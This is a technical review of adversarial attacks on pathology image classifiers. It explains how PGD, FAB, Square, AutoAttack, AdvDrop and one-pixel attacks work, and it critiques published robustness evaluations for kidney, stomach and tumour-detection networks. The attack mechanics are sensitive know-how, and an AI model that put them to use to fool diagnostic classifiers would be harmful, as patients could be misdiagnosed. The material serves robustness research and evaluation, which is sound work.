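PGD recalculates the gradient as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ l(f(xᵗ), y))),

where xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The symbol Π stands for projection, which brings the image back into the permitted range. Under an L∞ limit, projection is just clipping. Any value that has moved more than ε from its original goes back to the edge of the range, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back to 0 or 1.

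Suppose PGD starts from a pixel value of 0.5000, with a perturbation limit of ε = 0.0015 and a step size of α = 0.0005. Three upward steps raise the value to 0.5015, and projection cancels a fourth. If changes to other pixels flip the sign of this pixel's gradient after the second step, the third step lowers the value instead. FGSM cannot make this correction because it takes only one step.

PGD can start from the original tile or from a random point within the permitted range, and repeated random starts make the search less likely to get stuck at a point with low loss. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points for each of several images of handwritten digits and small photographs. The searches ended at very different images, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does, but acknowledged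 that there might be isolated images with much higher losses that such attacks would miss.

The conjecture assumes that PGD runs properly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two reasons it often does not. One is the fixed step size, α. The loss usually levels off after a few steps at a value that depends on α, so a large number of steps does not by itself make an attack strong.

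The other problem is the usual logarithmic loss, called cross-entropy. Each term of its gradient contains either 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the true class, or the probability of a wrong class. When p is very close to 1, all of these factors are close to zero, and the computer may round the gradient to exactly zero. PGD then stops changing the image, and the network looks robust only because the attack has no gradient to follow. This effect is called gradient masking.

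One of the defended networks Croce and Hein tested classified 81.3% of its test photographs correctly without an attack. An improved version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.7%, while a version with a different loss lowered it to 41.2%. Dividing the network's raw scores by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective, even though it changes none of the network's decisions.

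Their improved version, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks progress at set points, the first after 22% of the steps. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the previous checkpoint. After each halving, it resumes from the best image so far. The user sets only the total number of steps. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss beat the best of six ordinary PGD settings on 32 of 43 defended networks.

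### FAB

FGSM and PGD search for the perturbation with the highest loss within a fixed ε, while FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Croce and Hein (2019) designed FAB for the L1, L2 and L∞ norms in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*.

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of images to which the network gives equal scores for both. FAB treats the boundary as flat near the current image, which allows it to estimate the distance. For the correct class c and a wrong class k, the estimated L∞ distance is

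d = |f_k(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖₁,

the gap between the two scores divided by how fast the best permitted change can close it. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the distance to the boundary of every wrong class and choose the nearest.
2. Find the point on that flat boundary closest to the current image, and the point on it closest to the original tile.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, or slightly beyond it to make sure of crossing.
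4. If the predicted class has changed, record the image when it is the closest so far, then move a tenth of the way back towards the original tile.

The second point in step 2 and the move back in step 4 keep the search near the original tile. A short search along the line between the original and the best altered image then reduces the change a little further.

In the linear example, the absolute values of the weights add up to about 1,505, so a tile with a score of 1 lies 1/1,505, or about 0.00066, from the boundary. FAB would find that distance in a single run, which would show that the tile withstands ε = 0.00025 but not 0.00075 or 0.0015. PGD needs a separate run for each value of ε.

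For a deep network the boundary is curved, and finding the smallest change that crosses it is computationally infeasible. FAB therefore returns a change that works but may be larger than necessary. It has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the network's scores by a constant does not affect it, so it avoids the failure of the cross-entropy loss described above. It still needs informative gradients. Against one defended network in Croce and Hein's later comparison, FAB failed on every image, and accuracy stayed at 79.3%. Square, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.4%.

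### Square

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed a black-box attack that needs the score for each class, not only the final label.

The L∞ version first covers the tile with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour channel in a stripe up or down by ε at random. It then picks a square at a random position, chooses +ε or −ε at random for each colour channel inside it, and submits the result to the network. The attack keeps the new square if it narrows the gap between the true class's score and the highest wrong score, and discards it otherwise. The search stops when the network misclassifies the tile or the query budget runs out.

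The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. If the first ones cover 5% of a 224 by 224 tile, they are 50 pixels wide. If the algorithm is allowed 10,000 queries, it halves their area eight times, to a final width of 3 pixels. The large early squares change the score a lot, and the smaller ones then refine the pattern.

Square leaves nearly every value exactly ε above or below its original, because Andriushchenko and colleagues had observed that successful L∞ perturbations usually look like this. They justified the stripes and squares by how convolutional filters respond to such patterns. The attack is therefore particularly well suited to CNNs, which may partly explain a ViT's resistance to it.

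Square does not use gradients, so it is a useful check on the other attacks. On handwritten digits, it was the strongest single attack against most of the defended networks in Croce and Hein's comparison, ahead of attacks with full access to the network. It is slow because each attempt requires a query, and in the kidney experiment it took about 400 times as long as FGSM on ResNet. Allowing it only a few queries can also make a vulnerable network look robust.

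### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined these methods because each fails badly on some networks. Standard AutoAttack has four parts: Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD with a second loss, FAB, and Square with 5,000 queries. The three gradient-based parts each run for 100 steps. All settings are fixed in advance, so researchers testing their own defence cannot weaken the attack by choosing bad ones.

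The second loss is the difference of logits ratio, DLR. Let z stand for the network's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities, with z₍₁₎ the highest and z₍₃₎ the third highest:

DLR = −(z_y − max z_k) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), with the maximum over the wrong classes k.

Multiplying every score by the same constant scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same and no longer flattens when the classifier is extremely confident. Standard AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss, which aims at one chosen wrong class at a time and requires the fourth-highest score. A kidney classifier with three classes has no fourth score, so Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues cannot have applied the standard ensemble unchanged. They describe their ensemble as a combination of PGD, FAB and Square.

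Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 defended networks from earlier papers. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. For 48 of the 49 networks, it was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. Most of the earlier evaluations had used PGD or a weaker attack. Published robustness figures for pathology classifiers may also be too high if they come from a single attack.

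### Two checks on attack quality

AutoAttack succeeds on an image if at least one of its component attacks changes the classifier's prediction. It therefore succeeds on at least as many images as its strongest component. If PGD succeeds on tiles 1, 2 and 3, and Square on tiles 3 and 4, the ensemble succeeds on all four tiles. One defended network in Croce and Hein's study had a robust accuracy of 56.6%, 35.9%, 35.4% and 61.3% under the four component attacks separately, and 34.2% under all of them together.

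The rule holds only if each attack runs the same way in the ensemble as it does alone, on the same tiles, with the same ε and definition of success. In the kidney experiment, AutoAttack succeeded slightly less often than PGD against ResNet at all three small attack strengths. The tiles were the same, so the settings or the scoring must have differed.

The timings also suggest that the attacks had different settings inside AutoAttack. Square alone took 30.16 seconds per tile on the ViT, while all of AutoAttack took 6.74. AutoAttack must run Square on any tile that withstands PGD and FAB, and at the small attack strengths most ViT tiles withstood every attack. Square probably had far fewer queries inside AutoAttack than on its own. Unlike in a standard evaluation, AutoAttack's results here are therefore not the worst case over its component attacks. Counting every tile on which any attack succeeded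 would come closer to the worst case.

The other check compares single-step FGSM with multi-step PGD. If PGD starts at the original tile and its first step has size ε, that step produces the FGSM image. Later steps cannot lower the highest loss found so far. A well-tuned PGD attack that keeps its best image should therefore do at least as well as FGSM, and it should usually do better on a nonlinear network.

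When FGSM matches or beats PGD, PGD is probably poorly tuned. In the linear example, five PGD steps of 0.0001 from the original tile move the values by a total of 0.0005, a third of what ε = 0.0015 permits, and change the score by 0.75. A tile with a score of 1 therefore keeps its class, though FGSM would have changed it. PGD can also fail if its steps are so large that they jump back and forth across the best region, or if the loss has vanishing gradients.

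Against BiT, the larger CNN, FGSM succeeded slightly more often than PGD at each of the three small strengths, though random starting points might explain such small differences. FAB, which has no step size to tune, also beat PGD at these strengths, by a clear margin at the two higher ones. PGD as Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues ran it therefore probably understates how easy BiT is to attack. Weak attacks make any network look safer than it is, and they distort a comparison between networks if they are weaker against one than another.

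### AdvDrop

AdvDrop removes information from the image instead of adding a pattern to it. *AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method from JPEG compression. The algorithm first divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block, without yet losing any information, as a sum of wave patterns that range from broad gradations of brightness to fine texture. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength.

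Rounding discards information. A quantisation table holds a whole number q for each wave pattern, and the algorithm rounds that pattern's coefficient to the nearest multiple of q. A coefficient of 37 stays at 37 when q is 1, becomes 40 when q is 20, and becomes 0 when q is 80, which deletes the pattern from the block. JPEG uses tables designed around human vision, whereas AdvDrop starts with every q at 1 and repeatedly adjusts the entries by one in whichever direction makes the network more likely to err. It then converts the rounded blocks back into an image.

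Those adjustments require gradients, so this is a white-box attack. Rounding is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Duan and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve that they steepen during the search until it nearly matches the step function. In the original method, the gradients determine which patterns AdvDrop coarsens, although Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues describe it as dropping high-frequency features.

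AdvDrop's ε limits how far the entries of the quantisation table may move from 1. It does not limit the change to a pixel, so its values of 20, 40 and 60 in the kidney experiment are not comparable with the 0.0015 of the other attacks. Rounding with q = 20 can shift a single coefficient by 10, which in an 8 by 8 block can change a pixel by about 2.4 on the 0 to 255 scale, roughly six times the change that ε = 0.0015 allows. Up to 64 coefficients can change in each colour channel of a block.

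Duan and colleagues used AdvDrop to attack 2,000 photographs that a ResNet50 had classified correctly. The attack changed the predicted class for 98.55% of them at ε = 20 and for all of them at ε = 100, where the image files shrank by 36% on average. A larger ε permits every quantization table that a smaller one does, so the success rate should not fall as ε grows. It did fall for ResNet in the kidney experiment, so the AdvDrop searches there may have missed effective tables that the larger limits allowed.

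### A one-pixel attack on a mitosis classifier

An L0 limit caps the number of pixels an attack can change. In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) limited their attack to one pixel per tile, which they could change to any colour. They attacked an IBM classifier that detects mitoses, or dividing cells, in 64 by 64 pixel tiles of breast cancer tissue. They did not compare hospitals.

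The one-pixel attacks used only the classifier's confidence scores. Each candidate attack was a list of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The search method, differential evolution, began with 200 random candidates, combined them to make new ones and kept those that moved the score furthest. Searches on mitosis tiles averaged 44 rounds, or roughly 9,000 queries.

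Korpihalkola and colleagues attacked only tiles that the classifier had labelled correctly and with confidence. They report that 91% of the attacks on mitosis tiles brought the score below 0.5, as did 84% of the attacks in the opposite direction in bringing it above 0.5. Both figures leave out searches that stopped after the first 200 candidates, which mostly achieved next to nothing. Counting every attacked tile gives a different picture:

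| Attack | Reported successes | Tiles attacked | Share of all attacked tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitosis to normal | 3,407 | 5,343 | 64% |
| Normal to mitosis | 173 | 80,725 | 0.2% |

Changing one pixel often made the classifier miss a mitosis, but almost never made it detect one that wasn't there. The researchers suggest that the classifier responds to large dark blobs, which a single pixel can't imitate.

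The altered pixel was most often pure yellow, a colour that stands out in tissue stained pink and purple. A person who enlarged the tile could probably find it, and a simple filter for isolated odd pixels might remove it. The changes in the kidney experiment, by contrast, were spread over the whole tile and very faint at each point. A classifier's resistance to one kind of change is weak evidence of its resistance to the other.

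## Attacking classifiers at a second hospital

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues first tested their classifiers on ordinary slides from Aachen and Bern. They then attacked the same test sets with PGD and measured the patient-level AUROC again. The comparison shows how well a classifier that is accurate at an unfamiliar hospital withstands an attack there.

### The kidney and stomach experiments

The kidney classifiers were trained on 897 TCGA patients and the stomach classifiers on only 191, and each test set has 249 patients. Both tasks used the pipeline described earlier, with 100 random tiles per slide and averaged tile scores. Before each training run, the researchers discarded random tiles from the larger classes until every class had the same number, because otherwise a network could lower its loss by favouring the most common subtype.

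The researchers trained each network five times with different random seeds and tested every version on the same patients. The spread between the five results reflects chance in training, but it does not show how much results would vary between hospitals, because each task has only one test hospital.

The kidney training slides come from three separate TCGA projects, one for each subtype. If some hospitals contributed mainly to one project, a network could have learned to recognise those hospitals instead of the subtype, a risk Howard and colleagues warn about in their work on site signatures. That shortcut would not help at Aachen, where all the patients come from one hospital. ResNet still achieved a mean AUROC of 0.960 on clean images there (standard deviation 0.009 over the five runs), so it had probably learned real differences between the tumours. In the stomach task at Bern, its mean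 AUROC was 0.782 (standard deviation 0.014).

PGD then altered the test tiles. The patient-level results cover only this attack, perhaps because of computing time. With one slide per patient, the Aachen set has 24,900 tiles. At the published speeds, attacking each tile once on ResNet would take about 17 hours with PGD and about nine days with Square.

ResNet's mean AUROC fell as the attack strength rose:

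| PGD strength ε (0 to 1 scale) | Kidney, Aachen | Stomach, Bern |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.960 | 0.782 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.380 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.029 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.000 |

In the kidney task, the weakest attack raised the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 4.0% to 8.1%, and the strongest raised it to 57.1%. The stomach classifier's AUROC fell below 0.5 under the weakest attack, which changed each pixel value by at most a sixteenth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

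The kidney classifier was therefore vulnerable to attack despite its good external AUROC. External AUROC also would not have helped a hospital choose the more robust network, since a ViT with nearly the same clean AUROC at Aachen (0.958) still scored 0.827 under the strongest of these three attacks.

### Why the AUROC can fall to zero

To reduce the AUROC to zero, an attack has to move the scores of the two patient groups in opposite directions until every patient in the positive class scores below every patient in the negative class. Destroying the information in the slides would only reduce the AUROC to about 0.5, the value for uninformative scores.

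Take four stomach cancer patients with these invented scores for the intestinal subtype:

| True subtype | Clean score | Score after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Intestinal | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Intestinal | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Diffuse | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Diffuse | 0.20 | 0.55 |

On the clean slides, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. The attack lowers each intestinal patient's score by 0.35 and raises each diffuse patient's score by the same amount. Every intestinal patient now scores below every diffuse one, so the AUROC is 0. The scores still separate the subtypes perfectly, so anyone who knew about the attack could swap the two subtype names and get an AUROC of 1.

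The same swap would turn the stomach classifier's 0.000 under attack into 1.000, far above its clean 0.782. The gain would come from the attack, not from any improvement in the network. PGD raises the loss for the correct class y, so it pushes intestinal tiles one way and diffuse tiles the other. The direction of the perturbation therefore adds information about the diagnosis to the image.

The result also implies that the attack used the true subtypes. If the attack had only reversed the network's own ranking, it would have corrected the order of patients whom the network had ranked wrongly, and the AUROC would have been 1 − 0.782, or 0.218. In the example with four patients, such a reversal gives 0.25 instead of 0. An attacker who did not know the diagnosis could still overturn the network's predictions, but would also correct some of its errors.

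An AUROC of zero does not always mean that every patient gets the wrong label, because AUROC ignores cut-offs. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues name micro-averaged AUROC as their main measure, which is stricter when there are two subtypes. It compares each patient's score for the true subtype with every patient's score for the wrong one, including the patient's own. If it is exactly zero, every patient scores higher for the wrong subtype than for the true one, so the classifier mislabels them all. If the stomach results use this measure, 249 patients give 62,001 comparisons, and an average that rounds to 0.000 means that at most about 31 of them are in the right order.

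A mixture of patients whose predicted subtype was overturned and patients whose prediction stayed correct can give a value near the kidney result of 0.429. The result's closeness to 0.5 therefore does not show that the attack removed the subtype information.

A third subtype also changes how a successful attack affects the AUROC. Suppose an attack moves nearly all of a patient's score to one wrong subtype and leaves the true subtype and the remaining one equally close to zero. The true subtype then scores below one wrong subtype and roughly ties with the other. If this happened to every patient, the classifier would get every patient wrong, but the micro-averaged AUROC would be about 0.25. With two subtypes, the same complete failure gives an AUROC of 0. The gap between 0.429 for the kidney and 0.000 for the stomach therefore somewhat overstates the difference in fragility.

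### The weaker stomach classifier

The stomach classifier was less accurate on clean slides and also easier to attack, and the two could well be connected. A classifier that separates its subtypes poorly probably has more tiles close to the decision boundary, where smaller perturbations can change their class. In the linear example used to explain FGSM, a tile with a score of 1 changes class at an ε of about 0.00066, and a tile with a score of 0.3 does so at about 0.0002, which is small enough for even the weakest attack here.

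The experiments can't confirm this explanation because the stomach and kidney tasks differ in too many other ways. The stomach task has two subtypes instead of three, its training set has about a fifth as many patients, and the tissue and test hospital are different. Training a kidney classifier on 191 patients with only two of the subtypes would remove two of these differences and show whether it became as fragile as the stomach classifier.

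It is also unclear why the clean AUROC at Bern was only 0.782. Intestinal and diffuse stomach cancer may be hard to tell apart on any hospital's slides, or the classifier may have worked well on TCGA and lost accuracy at Bern. An AUROC for held-out TCGA patients would distinguish these explanations, but the main text does not give one.

### The missing half of the comparison

The same gap affects the attack results. To find out whether an unfamiliar hospital makes a classifier easier to attack, researchers need four measurements: clean and attacked slides from the training source, and clean and attacked slides from the new hospital. The main text of the kidney experiment supplies two of them:

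| Test patients | Clean AUROC | AUROC under PGD, ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|
| TCGA, held back from training | Not reported | Not reported |
| Aachen | 0.960 | 0.429 |

The attack lowered the network's AUROC by 0.531 at Aachen, but the published results don't show whether the change of hospital made the network more vulnerable. If the attack lowered the AUROC on held-back TCGA patients from 0.97 to 0.44, the loss would be 0.53, almost the same as at Aachen, and the change of hospital would have made little difference. If the AUROC on those patients fell only to 0.80, the loss would be 0.17, and the move to Aachen would have made the network much more vulnerable.

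TCGA pools slides from many hospitals, so researchers could further split the held-back patients into those from hospitals that also supplied training slides and those from hospitals that supplied none. A large difference between these groups would suggest that the unfamiliar hospital itself is the cause. If a difference appeared only at Aachen, the cause might instead be how TCGA selected its cases or some peculiarity of Aachen's slides.

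The attack must also be weak enough that it doesn't completely defeat the classifier on both groups of patients. At ε = 0.0015, the stomach classifier's AUROC at Bern was already 0.000. If it were also 0.000 on held-back TCGA patients, the test could not show which group was easier to attack. One solution is to measure the smallest change that fools the classifier on each tile, which FAB estimates directly. If the median tile needed a change of 0.0009 in TCGA and 0.0004 at Aachen, this measure would show the difference even if an ε of 0.0015 fooled the classifier on most tiles in both.

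### All four measurements for tumour detection

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) made the full comparison in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, using the CAMELYON17 tiles from *WILDS*. The task was tumour detection, not subtyping. They trained ResNet-50 networks on tiles from four hospitals and tested them on tiles from a fifth. The attack strength was 2/255, or about 0.0078 on the 0 to 1 scale.

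One network in the table was trained partly on attacked tiles, a method called adversarial training. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of correctly classified tiles that were misclassified after the attack.

| Training | Test tiles | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct tiles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Four training hospitals | 97.48% | 0.44% | 99.5% |
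| Ordinary | Unseen hospital | 93.56% | 0.10% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial | Four training hospitals | 95.31% | 83.33% | 12.6% |
| Adversarial | Unseen hospital | 91.41% | 61.04% | 33.2% |

The ordinary network failed almost completely under attack at both the familiar hospitals and the unseen one, so its vulnerability did not depend on a change of hospital. Its accuracy fell slightly less at the unseen hospital, by 93.5 percentage points compared with 97.0, only because it was less accurate there before the attack. The attack was five times as strong as the strongest PGD setting in the kidney table, which is too strong to show whether one hospital's tiles are easier to attack than another's.

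The attack did become considerably more effective against the adversarially trained network at the unseen hospital. It overturned 33.2% of the network's correct answers there, compared with 12.6% at the training hospitals, although clean accuracy was only about four points lower. An external test without an attack would have shown almost none of this increase in vulnerability.

The result has two possible explanations. Tiles from any unfamiliar hospital may lie closer to the decision boundary, in which case an ordinary network would probably show the same effect under a weaker attack. Or adversarial training may have taught the network to resist changes specifically to the training hospitals' images, so part of the protection was lost elsewhere. Repeating the test on the ordinary network with several smaller values of ε would help distinguish between these explanations.

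The result does not seem to depend on the choice of attack. As in the kidney experiment, standard AutoAttack cannot run unchanged with so few classes. The adversarially trained network's accuracies were nearly the same under ordinary PGD, at 84.23% for the training hospitals and 62.5% for the unseen one.

Differences between slides may account for part of the gap. The training hospitals' test tiles may come from the same slides as the training tiles, as they do in the standard *WILDS* split. If so, some of the extra vulnerability at the fifth hospital would also appear on new slides from the first four.

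The ResNet-50's clean accuracy at the unseen hospital was much higher than the 67.3% that the DenseNet-121 described earlier achieved at its second external hospital. Pretraining on ImageNet and a fourth training hospital probably both helped the ResNet-50. Staining is the main source of variation in this dataset, according to *WILDS*, and earlier researchers closed the accuracy gap between hospitals on a related version of it by varying the stain colours during training. The ordinary ResNet-50 came within four points of closing the gap but had almost no resistance to attack.

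Alhamoud and colleagues ran the same comparison on four collections of ordinary images, each divided into several sources. In every collection, the attack overturned a larger share of an adversarially trained network's correct answers on the unseen source than on the sources used in training. The share rose from about 18% to 25% in PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and from 26% to 86% in TerraIncognita. The size of the increase varied too much to predict what would happen at Aachen.

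A hospital cannot safely estimate the effect from how different its slides look, either. On PACS, Alhamoud and colleagues also measured certified robustness, which guarantees that no change within a given limit alters the predicted class. They compared the loss of this robustness on an unseen source with a standard measure of how much its images differ from the training images. Photographs differed most by this measure, yet when the researchers certified the network against image shifts, it was slightly more robust on photographs than on the sources it had trained on.

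### Attacks on held-back TCGA slides

Another experiment tested a classifier on attacked slides from its training archive, but not on any from a second hospital. Yao (2022), in *Combating Extreme Adversarial Vulnerabilities in WSI Classification*, attacked a classifier that distinguishes two subtypes of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The classifier's developers had trained it on part of a set of 1,001 TCGA slides, and Yao measured its accuracy on the remaining validation and test slides.

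The classifier lost much of its accuracy when Yao changed pixel values by about three steps on the 0 to 255 scale in fewer than 20 tiles per slide, out of an average of 13,255. A subtype classifier can therefore be highly vulnerable to attack on slides from the same archive as its training data. Foote and colleagues had found the same vulnerability in tumour detection within a single breast cancer dataset.

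Yao's experiment cannot fill the empty row of the kidney comparison. It used a different organ and a classifier that learns how much weight to give each tile instead of averaging all tiles equally. The perturbation was several times stronger than in the kidney experiment and covered only a few tiles. Any difference between Yao's results and those at Aachen could come from the organ, the classifier or the perturbation rather than the hospital.

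### Training at a single centre

*MorphGen* (Khan, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) trained each network on slides from one of the five CAMELYON17 centres and tested it on the others. TCGA and the four-hospital CAMELYON17 training set both mix slides from several institutions, so this design comes closest to the case of a hospital that develops a tumour detector from its own slides and then gives it to a neighbour. The researchers used tiles 512 pixels wide and put all of a patient's tiles in either the training set or the validation set.

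Without an attack, the choice of training centre made a large difference. With ordinary training, average accuracy at the other centres ranged from 53.8% to 72.8%:

| Training centre | Ordinary training | With varied colours and stains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.8% | 93.1% |
| 1 | 65.9% | 78.9% |
| 2 | 64.1% | 89.3% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 74.8% |
| 4 | 53.8% | 91.3% |
| Average | 62.4% | 85.5% |

The network trained on slides from centre 4 did barely better than chance at the other centres, assuming equal numbers of tumour and normal tiles. Varying the colours and stains of the training tiles raised its accuracy there to 91.3%, so a lack of usable information in centre 4's slides did not cause the poor result.

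The researchers also applied PGD at strengths from 0.5/255 to 2/255. Their own method, MorphGen, which trains the network to give a tile and an outline map of its cell nuclei similar features, had the highest accuracy at every strength. SFL, which also matches tiles with nucleus maps, came second. It was also second on clean tiles from other centres when the researchers did not vary the training colours. The best methods were therefore robust to both attacks and a change of centre, which fits the suggestion from Filiot and colleagues' fine-tuning results that the two kinds of robustness share some causes.

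The published attack results do not show whether a new centre makes the attack easier, because Khan and colleagues averaged them over validation tiles from all five centres without separating a network's own training centre from the other four. Separate figures could provide the four-way comparison for each of the five training centres. The networks trained with varied colours would be better to compare, because a network that is right only 54% of the time at other centres gives few correct answers based on the tissue that an attack could overturn.

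## Attack success rate on 450 tiles

The patient-level AUROCs cover only PGD. To compare all six attacks, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues ran each on the same random tiles from the Aachen kidney slides and reported an attack success rate (ASR), the share of tiles on which the attack succeeded. They counted an attack as successful "if the model's prediction score for the perturbed image changes". They must have meant a change in the predicted class, because nearly any change to a tile moves its scores a little, yet some of the published rates are below 1%. It is unclear how they treated tiles that the network misclassified before the attack, and papers differ on this.

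### Ways to count a success

Let N be the number of tiles tested and yᵢ the true class of tile i. The network predicts class cᵢ before the attack and cᵢ′ after it. Writing #{…} for the number of tiles that meet a condition, three definitions are:

- change rate = #{cᵢ′ ≠ cᵢ} / N, the share of all tiles whose predicted class changes;
- flip rate = #{cᵢ = yᵢ and cᵢ′ ≠ yᵢ} / N, the share of all tiles that go from right to wrong;
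- conditional flip rate = #{cᵢ = yᵢ and cᵢ′ ≠ yᵢ} / #{cᵢ = yᵢ}, the share of initially correct tiles that become wrong.

Suppose a network with three classes gets 70 of 100 tiles right before an attack, and the attack has these invented results:

| Before the attack | After the attack | Tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 28 |
| Right | Wrong | 42 |
| Wrong | Same wrong class | 21 |
| Wrong | The other wrong class | 6 |
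| Wrong | Right | 3 |

The predicted class changes on 42 + 6 + 3 = 51 tiles, so the change rate is 51%. The flip rate is 42%, and the conditional flip rate is 42/70, or 60%. The change rate includes three tiles on which the attack corrected the network's mistake.

The flip rate equals the clean accuracy multiplied by the conditional flip rate (here 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42), so it can never exceed the clean accuracy. This makes a poor classifier look robust. A classifier that gets 20 of 100 tiles right has a flip rate of at most 20%, even if the attack overturns every correct answer.

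*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) uses the conditional rate to separate the effect of the attack from errors the network was already making. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also divides by the number of images classified correctly before the attack. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) gets the same measure by attacking only correctly classified images.

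*SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image classifiers, calls the conditional rate the "fooling rate", calculates it for each class and averages the results. That average can differ from the pooled rate. If an attack flips 20 of 80 correctly classified clear cell tiles and 15 of 20 correctly classified chromophobe tiles, the pooled rate is 35% and the class average is 50%.

Some researchers count every image that is misclassified after the attack, including those that were misclassified before it. In the example with 100 tiles, that gives 69%. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) used this definition on four sets of medical images, one of which contains tissue tiles in nine classes. It tested networks pretrained on ImageNet without fine-tuning them. Random guessing among nine classes is wrong 89% of the time, so networks that had never learned the medical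 classes could have had a high ASR without any attack.

This also weakens one of Curl and colleagues' main findings, that ASR has almost no correlation with the size or visibility of the perturbation (linear correlations between −0.03 and 0.05 for the ViTs). White-box attacks on the ViTs had an average ASR of at least 99.5% on every dataset, so the rate could hardly rise with attack strength. Their recommendation to report perturbation size alongside ASR is still sensible.

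*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calculates the attack success rate by dividing the number of successfully perturbed images by the total number of images, then excludes the attacks a detector would catch. If an attack succeeds on half the images and the detector misses 10% of those successes, the rate falls from 50% to 5%.

### The published rates

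These are the ASRs of the normally trained kidney classifiers, with ε on the 0 to 1 scale:

| ε | Network | FGSM | PGD | Square | FAB | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | ResNet | 13.33% | 14.44% | 5.78% | 12.67% | 13.56% |
| 0.00025 | BiT | 16.44% | 16.22% | 2.22% | 19.78% | 19.78% |
| 0.00025 | ViT | 2.22% | 2.22% | 0.6% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 0.00075 | ResNet | 32.67% | 34.67% | 13.56% | 29.78% | 33.11% |
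| 0.00075 | BiT | 35.56% | 33.78% | 7.56% | 43.56% | 44.44% |
| 0.00075 | ViT | 6.44% | 7.33% | 2.00% | 6.00% | 6.44% |
| 0.0015 | ResNet | 46.00% | 50.22% | 24.00% | 44.44% | 48.67% |
| 0.0015 | BiT | 46.00% | 45.56% | 15.78% | 56.44% | 56.89% |
| 0.0015 | ViT | 12.89% | 14.44% | 3.11% | 12.00% | 13.33% |
| 0.1 | ResNet | 64.22% | 64.00% | 54.89% | 52.00% | 54.89% |
| 0.1 | BiT | 62.00% | 63.33% | 58.00% | 58.00% | 58.00% |
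| 0.1 | ViT | 55.11% | 60.89% | 55.78% | 55.11% | 55.78% |

The original has "4356%" for FAB against BiT at ε = 0.00075, evidently with the decimal point missing.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues give two sample sizes. Their results section and the note under the table give 450 tiles, but their statistics section gives 450 tiles "per class", which would make 1,350 for three subtypes. The reported rates suggest that the total was 450. One tile in 450 is 0.222%, so 13.33% is 60 tiles and 14.44% is 65. All 69 rates for the normally trained networks, including nine for AdvDrop, correspond to whole numbers of tiles out of 450, apart from rounding. With 1,350 tiles, only one in three possible rates would be a multiple of 1/450, so about two thirds of the results should have fallen between those multiples.

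The same arithmetic suggests that each rate comes from one trained network. An average over five training runs, like those behind the patient-level AUROCs, could be any multiple of 1/2,250, so most averages would not be multiples of 1/450. The ASRs therefore probably do not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

### The ceiling at ε = 0.1

At ε = 0.1, AutoAttack's ASR is only 54.89% for ResNet, 58.00% for BiT and 55.78% for ViT. AutoAttack should defeat the classifiers on almost every tile at this ε, which is about 67 times the next strength in the table. In the tumour detection experiment by Alhamoud and colleagues, an attack less than a tenth as strong reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to below 1%. Square has the same three rates as AutoAttack, and PGD has higher ones, although AutoAttack includes a version of PGD.

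A likely explanation is that Square and AutoAttack flipped the prediction on every tile the networks had classified correctly before the attack, so their success rates could go no higher. The rates would match the table exactly if ResNet had classified 247 of the 450 clean tiles correctly, BiT 261 and ViT 251.

The attacks' methods fit this explanation. Square searches only until the network misclassifies the tile, and FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong class, so neither needs to alter a tile that was misclassified from the start. PGD has no comparable stopping rule, so it keeps raising the loss and can push an already misclassified tile from one wrong subtype to the other. That counts as a success if success is measured by a change of class. PGD changed 288 tiles for ResNet at ε = 0.1, so at least 41 of them would have been wrong before the attack.

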